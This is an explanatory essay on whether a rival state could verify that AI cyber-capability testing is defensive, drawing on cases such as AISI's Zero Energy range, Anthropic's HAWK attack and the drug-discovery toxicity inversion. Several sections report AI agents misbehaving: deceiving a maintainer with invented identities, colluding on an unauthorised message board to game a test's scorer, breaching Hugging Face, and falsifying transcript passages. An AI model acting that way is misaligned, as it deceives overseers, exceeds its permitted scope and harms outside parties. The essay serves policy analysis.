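# Verifying that a rival state's AI capability testing is defensive

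## What is being tested, and why a rival might fear it

Governments and AI companies test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. They say they do this to learn what they will have to defend against. A rival government that hears of the testing learns that people are measuring how well an AI system can attack, but has no simple way to find out why. The problem of verification is whether one state could convince another that such testing is defensive, and what each would have to reveal to do so.

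### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published the results of one such test. AISI had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, for AI models to attack. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models from the American company OpenAI broke into the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled.

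*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute spent five months on the network. A security firm helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier practice networks, it contained no weak path for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 each. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older OpenAI model failed every time. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

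If a rival's intelligence service had heard about this testing from a contractor instead of the institute's website, it would know that a state laboratory had built a copy of a well-defended company network, obtained a model before its public release, had the model's safeguards switched off, and recorded how much time and money each break-in took. An organisation preparing to attack companies abroad might do exactly the same. Publishing an explanation offers limited reassurance, because a state with offensive plans could publish the same one.

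In an earlier test by the same institute, AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) took action against real people and organisations. In July 2026 its researchers set the agents a cybersecurity challenge, with filters off and open internet access, and ran it 122 times across seven models. Agents took such action in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, and used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but an outsider who managed to trace the traffic would have found a government computer trying to corrupt public software. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened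 internet access and added live monitoring, and it was ready to resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Models, weights and compute

A *model* is a computer program whose abilities come from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Training* means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the program does well on examples. The weights make up the model, and anyone who holds them can copy them as a file. *Compute* means the specialised chips needed to train and run a model, and the amount of calculation done on them.

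*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) describes two stages of training. Pre-training gives a model broad ability by training it on an enormous body of data, often on a task as simple as predicting the next word. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose, with far less data and at a small fraction of the original cost. In Hickey's example, a general object-recognition model fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data might detect the movements of an adversary's missiles.

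Foreign observers may be able to detect the pre-training of an advanced model with satellites and sensors, because it takes a great deal of power and water and gives off heat. But the model is at its most general at that stage, and its training data reveal little about its intended use. The fine-tuning data would reveal much more, but fine-tuning is cheap and easy to hide. Hickey notes that model weights are also small enough as files to be moved without easy detection. Testing is cheaper still, with a median run on Zero Energy costing $168.

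A state also does not have to train its own model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model and remove its safety measures. AISI has found that leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities that the best closed models had four to seven months earlier.

### What the tests are for

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Much of the difficulty is in judging whether it would help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that an impressive score means little without knowing who would use the model and what they could already do without it. It compares an actor's money, expertise, materials and access to rungs on a ladder, to which a model adds more. A model may explain uranium enrichment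 to a novice who is still nowhere near a bomb, because it doesn't supply centrifuges. The same explanation could be more useful to a state that already has them. CSIS also says evaluators should ask whether the ability strengthens defence.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking or misusing one's own system to find its weaknesses. An evaluation measures a particular ability, while a red team looks for problems that nobody thought to measure. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) says that red teams are usually told to think like a bad actor. It warns that both methods give only a partial view, because testers can never ask a large model enough questions to reveal everything it can do.

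This explains some of what looks sinister from outside. The institute turns filters off because it wants to know the most a model can do, and a refusal would teach it little about that. It allowed internet access in the July test because a capable human attacker would have it. The results also give defenders some warning. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. That model, from the American company Anthropic, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Less than eight months later, the result on a much harder network was 12 successes in 12 attempts. This information would be useful both to a company deciding how fast to repair its systems and to an agency deciding whether to buy an AI hacker.

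The tester and the rival are also likely to have different attackers in mind. Shoker and her co-authors wrote in 2024 that the British institute limited its work on misuse to non-state actors, which would cover terrorists and criminals. A foreign ministry reading the Zero Energy result would instead picture GCHQ with the same model, and GCHQ starts near the top of the CSIS ladder.

### The security dilemma

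In its simplest form, a *security dilemma* starts when one state takes a step for its own safety and another, unable to see the motive, feels less safe and responds in kind. The first state then reads that response as a threat. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. Hickey, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, says that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on how well each side can tell the other's offensive capabilities from its defensive ones, which is called distinguishability. Hickey concedes that critics find this theory vague and hard to test, but it describes recent events fairly well.

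In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in bulk, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. The ability alone was enough to worry him. Martin (2026) observes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

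Chen left out China's own operations. Martin recalls leaked documents that Recorded Future News had reported on earlier in the year. They appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and possibly for training AI to support those attacks. If the documents are genuine, they reveal the intended targets. A foreign analyst gets no such clue from Zero Energy, and most testing programmes will look more like it than like the platform in the leaked documents.

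American use of Mythos gives a rival better grounds for doubt. In June 2026 an official told the Associated Press that US intelligence agencies had used the model to test their own classified systems, and that it identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into" almost all of those systems. The official's claim was narrower. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* makes clear that finding a flaw within hours does not mean exploiting it within hours. On either account the work was defensive, because the government was looking for vulnerabilities in its own systems.

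The Financial Times, however, reported that the National Security Agency was also using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations. If the report is right, American intelligence has used the same model for both defense and offense, and a Chinese observer who learned only that the agencies had Mythos could not tell which they were using it for.

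A rival might reasonably reply that purpose hardly matters, because good intentions this year give little assurance about next year if a model can be switched from defence to attack with almost no effort. But the test did not create the ability it measured. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the institute had published anything. The institute gained access to a version without safeguards and learned how that version breaks into systems. The state can use that knowledge to warn the people at risk or keep it for later use, and a rival has good reason to care which it does.

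### Three different questions

"Is that testing defensive?" often stands in for three separate questions, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

Whether an activity is *military or civilian* depends on who does it and for whom. Hickey thinks this question has to come first because it applies at every stage of an AI system's development, whereas it makes little sense to call a warehouse of chips offensive or defensive. The answer is not always clear. The British institute sits in a civilian department, but an arm of an intelligence agency reviews its designs.

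Whether an activity is defensive or offensive depends on how someone intends to use the result. With older weapons, a rival could sometimes infer the purpose from the equipment. Hickey cites the American Aegis missile-defence system, which can stop short- and medium-range missiles but little else. According to him, those limits let Washington show Moscow in 2009 that the system was aimed at Iran. A model that can find flaws in one power company's software can probably find them in another's, at home or abroad, so its design cannot reassure a rival in the same way.

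The answers to these two questions can combine in any way. American agencies searching their own classified systems were doing defensive security work for the state. Martin mentions a Chinese-speaking group that used Anthropic's Claude models to look for software flaws and found several that the product's maker didn't know about. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Students are civilians, but whether their work was defensive depends on whom they told about the flaws.

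The third question is whether an activity obeys an agreed rule. Strictly speaking, this is the only question verification can answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines *verification* as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. The state that tries to show it is complying is the *prover*, and the state that checks is the *verifier*. Under a mutual agreement, each state has both roles.

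Inspectors cannot observe a state's intentions, so a rule has to depend on something they can observe. A treaty might, for example, allow states to test models without safeguards only on networks with no connection to the internet, which an inspector could check. The British test of July 2026 would have broken that rule despite its defensive purpose, while a military unit could rehearse an attack on a sealed copy of a foreign power grid without breaking it. Negotiators could add conditions, such as requiring testers to report any new flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time. Each condition would bring the rule closer to what the parties care about, but a determined cheat could still use the flaw until the last permitted day and then report it.

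Baker and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Even if a verifier proved that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, they write, it would take a separate analysis to show that the limit addresses the danger. They divide the checking into two jobs, confirming that a state's declared activities are what it says they are and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. The second looks much harder for AI testing. Their methods cover work that occupies thousands of chips for months and, to limit intrusion, exclude smaller activities, so a $168 break-in would be far too small to be covered.

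No agreement known to be in force in December 2026 verifies the purpose of AI testing. Baker and his co-authors found in 2025 that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies needed to verify even simpler rules about how states train and deploy large models.

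## Steps that capability testing and weapons work share

A cyber evaluation usually has six steps. Testers describe the threat, build tasks, work out how to get the model's best performance, run it on the tasks, score the runs and write a report. An agency that wanted to use AI to break into foreign networks would take nearly all the same steps, since it too would need to know what a model can do before relying on it. Each step also produces something that could be reused.

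### From threat model to report

The work starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack, what they would go after and where AI would help them. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that most cyber testing was ad hoc, lacked systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack and did not show defenders where to concentrate. In a typical attack, the intruder studies the target, gets in, moves from machine to machine and then steals or breaks something. If AI speeds up one phase but the next still takes a team of experts several weeks, the attacker has gained little. A defender can use this analysis to decide what to protect first, and an attacker could use it to decide which jobs are worth automating.

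The next step is to design the tasks. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It moved on to *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and later to simulated attacks with many steps. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public capture-the-flag exercises had become too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The institute therefore designed its own *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

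Other testers start from real software. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 tasks based on flaws that affected popular programs. In each task, the AI agent receives proof that a flaw exists and has to develop it into an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not permit. Irregular, a commercial testing company, keeps racks of physical phones and routers for *FrontierCyber*. It plants no flaws in them and doesn't tell the model where to look. It sets only the system, the objective (such as reading a phone's messages) and the starting position, so that different models face the same problem. An offensive unit could use equipment like this to rehearse or to choose between models.

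*Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Testers often start with a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. For one internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) used models with reduced refusals and switched off its classifiers, the separate filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. Testers also need a *harness*, the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again. A model that will attack on instruction and a good harness to run it in are probably the products of an evaluation that an offensive unit would want most.

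But defenders need such models too. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a break-in, the models' filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

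Some elicitation is just encouragement. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to use Claude Mythos Preview to improve known attacks against AES, a widely used cipher that cryptographers have studied for more than two decades. At first the model treated the problem as hopeless. A researcher told it that models tend not to try when they think something is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its harness to look for new ideas. Within days it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack.

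A low score may show only that the testers didn't try very hard. It can also go out of date without a new product launch. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one of its ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

Test runs produce transcripts and working exploits. If the target is real, they also reveal flaws that its maker does not know about. In one Irregular challenge, a model combined several vulnerabilities in a mobile device to reach private information. Irregular says it is reporting its initial findings to the companies affected. An offensive unit would keep such an exploit instead of reporting it, but even a tester that reports it has a working way into other people's devices until the company releases a fix.

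Scoring is often automatic. The tester hides a flag where only a successful attacker could read it, and a program checks whether the model has returned the right text. Irregular also plants markers to detect partial success. A phone's browser, for example, has no legitimate way to detect which other apps are installed. If the name of a specially installed app turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reached the objective. Experts review whatever the program cannot score. A developer uses the scores to judge how dangerous its model is, and an offensive unit could use them to work out what each success costs and which half-finished attacks deserve more work.

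The public report usually gives success rates and costs. The tester keeps the transcripts, the exploits and any list of unrepaired flaws, which are the things a rival has most reason to worry about.

### When the score becomes the training signal

A program that checks whether an attack worked can also help train a model to attack. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the behavior in successful attempts more likely. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes giving a model 1.0 point for a correct flag and 0.1 for putting the answer in the right format. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), the task was to gain full control of a Linux computer, and the main reward depended on a check that the model had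 done so.

The Chinese company Xiaomi did this on a much larger scale. Its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models that the company trained on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity together. In the security tasks, the model gets a program with a known flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. Complicated programs can crash in dozens of ways, so Xiaomi's check accepts an input only if the type of error and its location in the code both match the recorded flaw. Xiaomi says the check had to be accurate and use little compute because it "doubles as the RL reward".

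The basic arithmetic is simple, leaving out some refinements. The model makes 16 attempts at a task. Let Rᵢ be the reward for attempt i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let R̄ be the average reward over all 16. The *advantage* of an attempt is then

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so Xiaomi's software filters those tasks out. Good training tasks are therefore ones the model solves some of the time. Evaluators look for similar tasks, because a test that every model passes or every model fails can't be used to rank them.

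Cybersecurity made up only 4% of Xiaomi's training tasks. The whole reinforcement-learning stage cost $2.6 million for the larger model, so if security tasks cost as much as the others, they accounted for about $100,000. The larger model scored 94 on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws, up from 40 for Xiaomi's previous large model, and 17.8 on ExploitGym, up from 0.2. Better general training probably explains part of the gain.

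The smaller of Xiaomi's two new models scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly above the larger one, but only 6.0 on ExploitGym. *ExploitBench* (2026) offers a likely reason, which is that triggering a bug and using it to take control of a computer are fundamentally different tasks. Xiaomi's security training rewarded only triggering bugs.

Developers can also train models on old test runs without reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues assembled 658 capture-the-flag exercises, had existing models attempt them and kept the successful transcripts. They then fine-tuned other models on 486 of those transcripts. The fine-tuned models beat strong baselines by up to 9.9 percentage points on three security tests. Setting up one exercise can take an expert an hour, but the researchers' software did it in half a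 second on average.

A state that has tested models thoroughly already has much of what it would need to train a model that is better at attacks. It would still have to decide to do so, but an outsider might see no change, because the tasks, the harness and the scoring program could stay the same.

### Where the paths part

An evaluator wants results that apply to many systems, while an attacker has to get into a particular one. Irregular notes that installing an app, enabling a service or changing a setting can create or remove a path for the attacker. An exploit that works on a tester's phone may fail on a minister's. An offensive unit therefore needs to know its target's software versions and network layout, and it would build its range to match. The leaked documents about the Chinese rehearsal platform, if genuine, describe this kind of preparation. A defender may build an equally exact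 copy, but normally of its own network.

Attackers also need reliability. An evaluator learns something important when a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, but an intruder who fails seven times has probably alerted the victim. Some benchmarks in *ExploitBench*'s comparison score a model on its best results over as many as 30 attempts, a standard that would not suit a secret operation. Months spent making one exploit work every time would be hard to explain as testing. But this sign is becoming less useful as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy every time, apparently without any such preparation.

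Concealment used to distinguish weapons work from testing more clearly. AISI's earlier ranges were small, undefended networks where the model started with access, so it didn't need to avoid detection. But a test without defenders may overstate what a model could do to a defended company, and testers are trying to correct this. Irregular already sets tasks in which the model's foothold must survive a reboot. It says that future tasks could require the model to avoid triggering alerts, which an intelligence agency would also want. Evaluators have much less reason to practise hiding who was responsible for an attack, for example by imitating another country's hackers.

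Stockpiling flaws is harder to spot because a tester only has to leave them unreported. If the tester reports a flaw to the software's maker, it loses most of its value for attack once users install the repair; otherwise it keeps that value. Whatever a government's written policy on disclosure, an outsider cannot easily distinguish an agency that is withholding ten flaws from one that found none.

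Links to operational units may be more visible. An evaluation team gives its results to developers, regulators and the owners of vulnerable systems, while an offensive programme gives them to people who have targets and permission to attack, and probably wants their help choosing the tasks. Shared expertise proves little by itself, since the review of Zero Energy by an arm of GCHQ would make sense even if the only aim were defence. A regular flow of exploits from the testers to an operations unit would be much stronger evidence, but it would happen on classified systems, where a rival is unlikely to see it.

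### A drug-discovery model turned around

A well-known exercise of this kind comes from chemistry. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* traces it to one of a series of conferences on new technology held by the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's federal institute for nuclear, biological and chemical protection. The conference discussed how AI for drug discovery could help someone design biochemical weapons. Ekins, who runs the North Carolina company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and three co-authors, led by Fabio Urbina, decided to test this and published the result in 2022.

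Researchers had a drug-design model that normally proposed new molecules and penalised any it predicted to be toxic. For the exercise, they reversed the penalty to reward predicted toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in drug design, reports that the model generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. Suuberg (2022), in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, quotes the figure of 40,000 from the paper that reported the exercise.

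The researchers made none of the molecules. According to the review, the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but did not establish whether the new structures were as poisonous as predicted. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from King's College London, co-author Filippa Lentzos's university, called the paper a "wake-up call" for drug companies. Von Csefalvay's reply, *A different shade of grey* (2022), dismissed the fear as unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough chemical agents. That is a fair point about states, which can choose from many known poisons, but it doesn't make the model harder to redirect.

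A foreign government would have had almost no chance of noticing six hours of computing at a small company. If it had obtained the files, they might have looked much like the early files of a weapons programme. It would have found thousands of predicted poisons, drawn up after a conference at a state laboratory for chemical defence, and learned that US government health grants had helped pay for the company's software.

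The best evidence that the testing is not weapons work would be that nobody had produced a weapon. Inspectors can check for this in chemistry, because a weapons programme must eventually buy ingredients and produce the agent. Biodefence laboratories that work with live pathogens cannot offer the same reassurance. Cyber work has no equivalent production stage to inspect, because an exploit that works in a test may need adapting to its target but does not need to be manufactured.

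### An attack on a candidate standard

HAWK is a *digital signature scheme*, a mathematical method for showing that a message or website is authentic. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that an international team, including Leiden researchers, designed it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to attack it.

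One Anthropic researcher worked with a group of Claude agents that could use mathematical software and published papers. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. HAWK's security rests on a regular grid of points called a lattice. Mathematicians had already proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether one existed. One agent rejected the idea too early. A second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

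Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. But HAWK's designers would have to double its key size to restore the original security, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

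Nobody had deployed the HAWK signature scheme, so the attack gave no one access to anything. But an intelligence agency that knew about the weakness could have kept quiet, let the scheme become a standard, and had a head start on anyone else who wanted to forge signatures. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July, with code that demonstrates it. A rival's mathematicians can check the attack, and publication destroyed whatever advantage secrecy might have brought. This is strong evidence that the finding served defence.

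That evidence covers only one finding, and Anthropic had given advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners, so a rival might reasonably suspect that American officials learned of the weakness first. The company says it has found attacks on weakened versions of other ciphers but has not yet published the details, partly because checking takes so long. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished result is still waiting to be checked or is being deliberately kept secret.

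### A test that became a break-in

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had been told to exploit flaws that could not be exploited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had made contact on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face.

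OpenAI first said the agents were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents got into Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and moved through several internal systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this required at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

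When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose it was. It had reported the matter to law enforcement. The attacker's software offered one clue, since it seemed to be built on a harness for security research, but a criminal group or an intelligence service could also use one. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

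A government on bad terms with Washington might have been less forgiving if the victim had been one of its own companies. For five days it would have had evidence of a large, well-organised attack, followed by an American company's assurance that it was an accident. The assurance appears to have been true, but the government could not have confirmed it from the traffic. Although nobody at OpenAI had planned it, the agents had studied a particular target, pursued it for days and used previously unknown flaws against it, which would normally suggest a deliberate operation.

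Other tests reached real systems that summer. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. A configuration error had left the test connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. In the British incident that July, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A faulty prompt had led some of the agents to conclude wrongly that they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope.

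In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days on the company's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse them. Even then, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents under investigation had falsified. OpenAI could also redact the published findings, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cuts it points out. To establish the same facts, a foreign inspector would need at least as much access, including detailed records of how a rival's most advanced models attack.

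## What ambiguous evidence can tell a rival

A rival government will rarely get the access that METR had at OpenAI. It usually has to judge a testing programme from outside, by how secret the work is, who pays for it and what the testers do with the flaws they find. The harm a wrong guess would do depends partly on the kind of contest the two states are in.

### Jervis's four situations

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, asked when states that only want to keep what they have can protect themselves without frightening one another. He thought the answer depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining these two factors gives four situations.

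| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell the postures apart** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm as aggressors do | The security dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

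When outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one, peaceful states can recognise each other and agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. They also get some warning, because an aggressor has to build those weapons first, which usually takes time.

Leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter as much as the technology itself. According to Jervis, Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case because governments thought attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. The weapons of the time favoured defence, and he argued that if governments had understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable situation.

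AI cyber testing may be another doubly dangerous case. The 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis later helped compile include an overall advantage for attackers and a close similarity between offence and defence, though both are open to dispute. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments for each side and found that scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage, but have not reached a consensus. Attackers need to succeed only once and can choose when to strike, while defenders design the network and can monitor it. Lohn considered how AI might change each argument and concluded that there was no single answer for the whole field. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy doesn't settle the question in favour of attack, because nobody was defending that network and a company can use the same ability to find its own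 flaws first.

Outsiders can't learn much from the model itself about whether a state's testing is defensive. But Jervis was writing about policies as well as weapons, and a policy of reporting flaws to software makers leaves a public trail. The advance warning he hoped for is harder to get, because a state that has tested a model thoroughly may need very little time to start attacking with it.

The closest thing to capability testing in the 1978 article is research into hunting submarines. Jervis regarded submarine-launched missiles as defensive, because they probably weren't accurate enough to destroy many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. A state could therefore reassure its rival by giving up the technology for finding submarines. But it would not know what the rival might be able to do, and could not be confident that its own submarines were safe.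 AI evaluators give much the same reason for building attacks. Jervis also expected that a state sure of its own good intentions would assume its rival did not feel threatened by such research, which he thought could easily lead to escalating tensions.

### Weighing a sign

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a suspicion. Suppose a rival's analysts think there is a 20% chance that a foreign testing programme is offensive, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) They then learn that the programme is secret. The rule, in its odds form, is

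odds after = odds before × P(sign if offensive) ÷ P(sign if defensive)

where P means probability. Dividing the first of these probabilities by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. If 90% of offensive programmes are secret and 60% of defensive ones are too, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability is 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. The table gives the same calculation for a programme that promptly reports the flaws it finds.

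| Sign | If offensive | If defensive | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the programme is offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| Secrecy | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 27% |
| Prompt disclosure | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | about 6% |
| Prompt disclosure, once offensive programmes imitate it | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | about 16% |

Secrecy makes little difference because defensive programmes have good reasons for it, such as keeping unrepaired flaws away from criminals. Disclosure makes a large difference, but only while offensive programmes seldom do it. Once 60% of them disclose, disclosure lowers the suspicion only from 20% to 16%. If they imitated defensive programmes perfectly, it would not lower the suspicion at all. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay on deception, gives an example in which predators copy the mating signal of their prey. If mates and predators are equally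 likely to send the signal, the likelihood ratio is one and the signal no longer helps to tell them apart.

A sign therefore stays informative only if it is hard to fake, meaning that it hinders an offensive programme more than a defensive one. In an old example, Jervis noted that Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours did, which made supply harder for any invader but also for a Russian army advancing west. A state planning such an advance would have had to accept a serious handicap to offer that reassurance.

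Reporting a software flaw is a similar sign, because it deprives an attacker of a weapon but takes nothing from a defender. However, AI may be making this sign easier to fake. An agency whose models find flaws in bulk could report dozens of minor ones and keep the most valuable secret. A rival should therefore give more weight to the value of the reported flaws than to their number. By that measure, Anthropic's publication of the attack on HAWK is substantial evidence of defensive intent.

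Analysts can also go wrong by counting one sign several times. Suppose they learn that the programme has a classified budget, publishes no papers, occupies a guarded building and forbids its staff to talk. If they treat these as four independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.5, they multiply the odds by about five and arrive at a probability of 56%. But all four may follow from a single decision to classify the work. If so, the analysts have learned little more than that the programme is secret, and the probability should be close to 27%. They can just as easily be falsely reassured if they count ten reported flaws as ten separate signs of good faith when one press office chose them all.

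The arithmetic doesn't determine the starting estimate. Analysts who begin at 50% will still be at 20% after seeing prompt disclosure that nobody has learned to imitate, while their more trusting colleagues will be at 6%. Analysts may also have very few confirmed offensive programmes from which to estimate the percentages. The example also assumes that a programme is either offensive or defensive. If the reports about the National Security Agency are right, the same organisation may use a model for both purposes, and would presumably report some flaws and keep others secret.

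### Why reassurance exposes

Better access is the obvious remedy for weak evidence, but it also lets inspectors learn other things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state can show it isn't arming by letting the other side inspect, so fear of secret cheating should not by itself prevent an agreement. However, a team sent to confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

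Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let λ be the probability that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and τ the probability that monitoring detects it. S is the value both sides gain by avoiding an arms race or war. G is the advantage of having the new weapon over facing punishment for cheating. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the monitor can make compliance worthwhile if

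[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The part in brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds and the weapon becomes known or because monitoring catches it first. The right-hand side is what the cheat expects to gain. With invented values of S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, and a 10% chance of success, monitoring has to catch a cheat at least a third of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, that minimum rises to seven times in eight.

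An agreement about AI testing would probably need a high rate of detection, because retraining an already tested AI model can be cheap and quick. The bargaining model may even be too optimistic here. It assumes that a state that cheats successfully will reveal its new weapon to bargain with it, but an agency with a store of unknown software flaws would want to keep them hidden.

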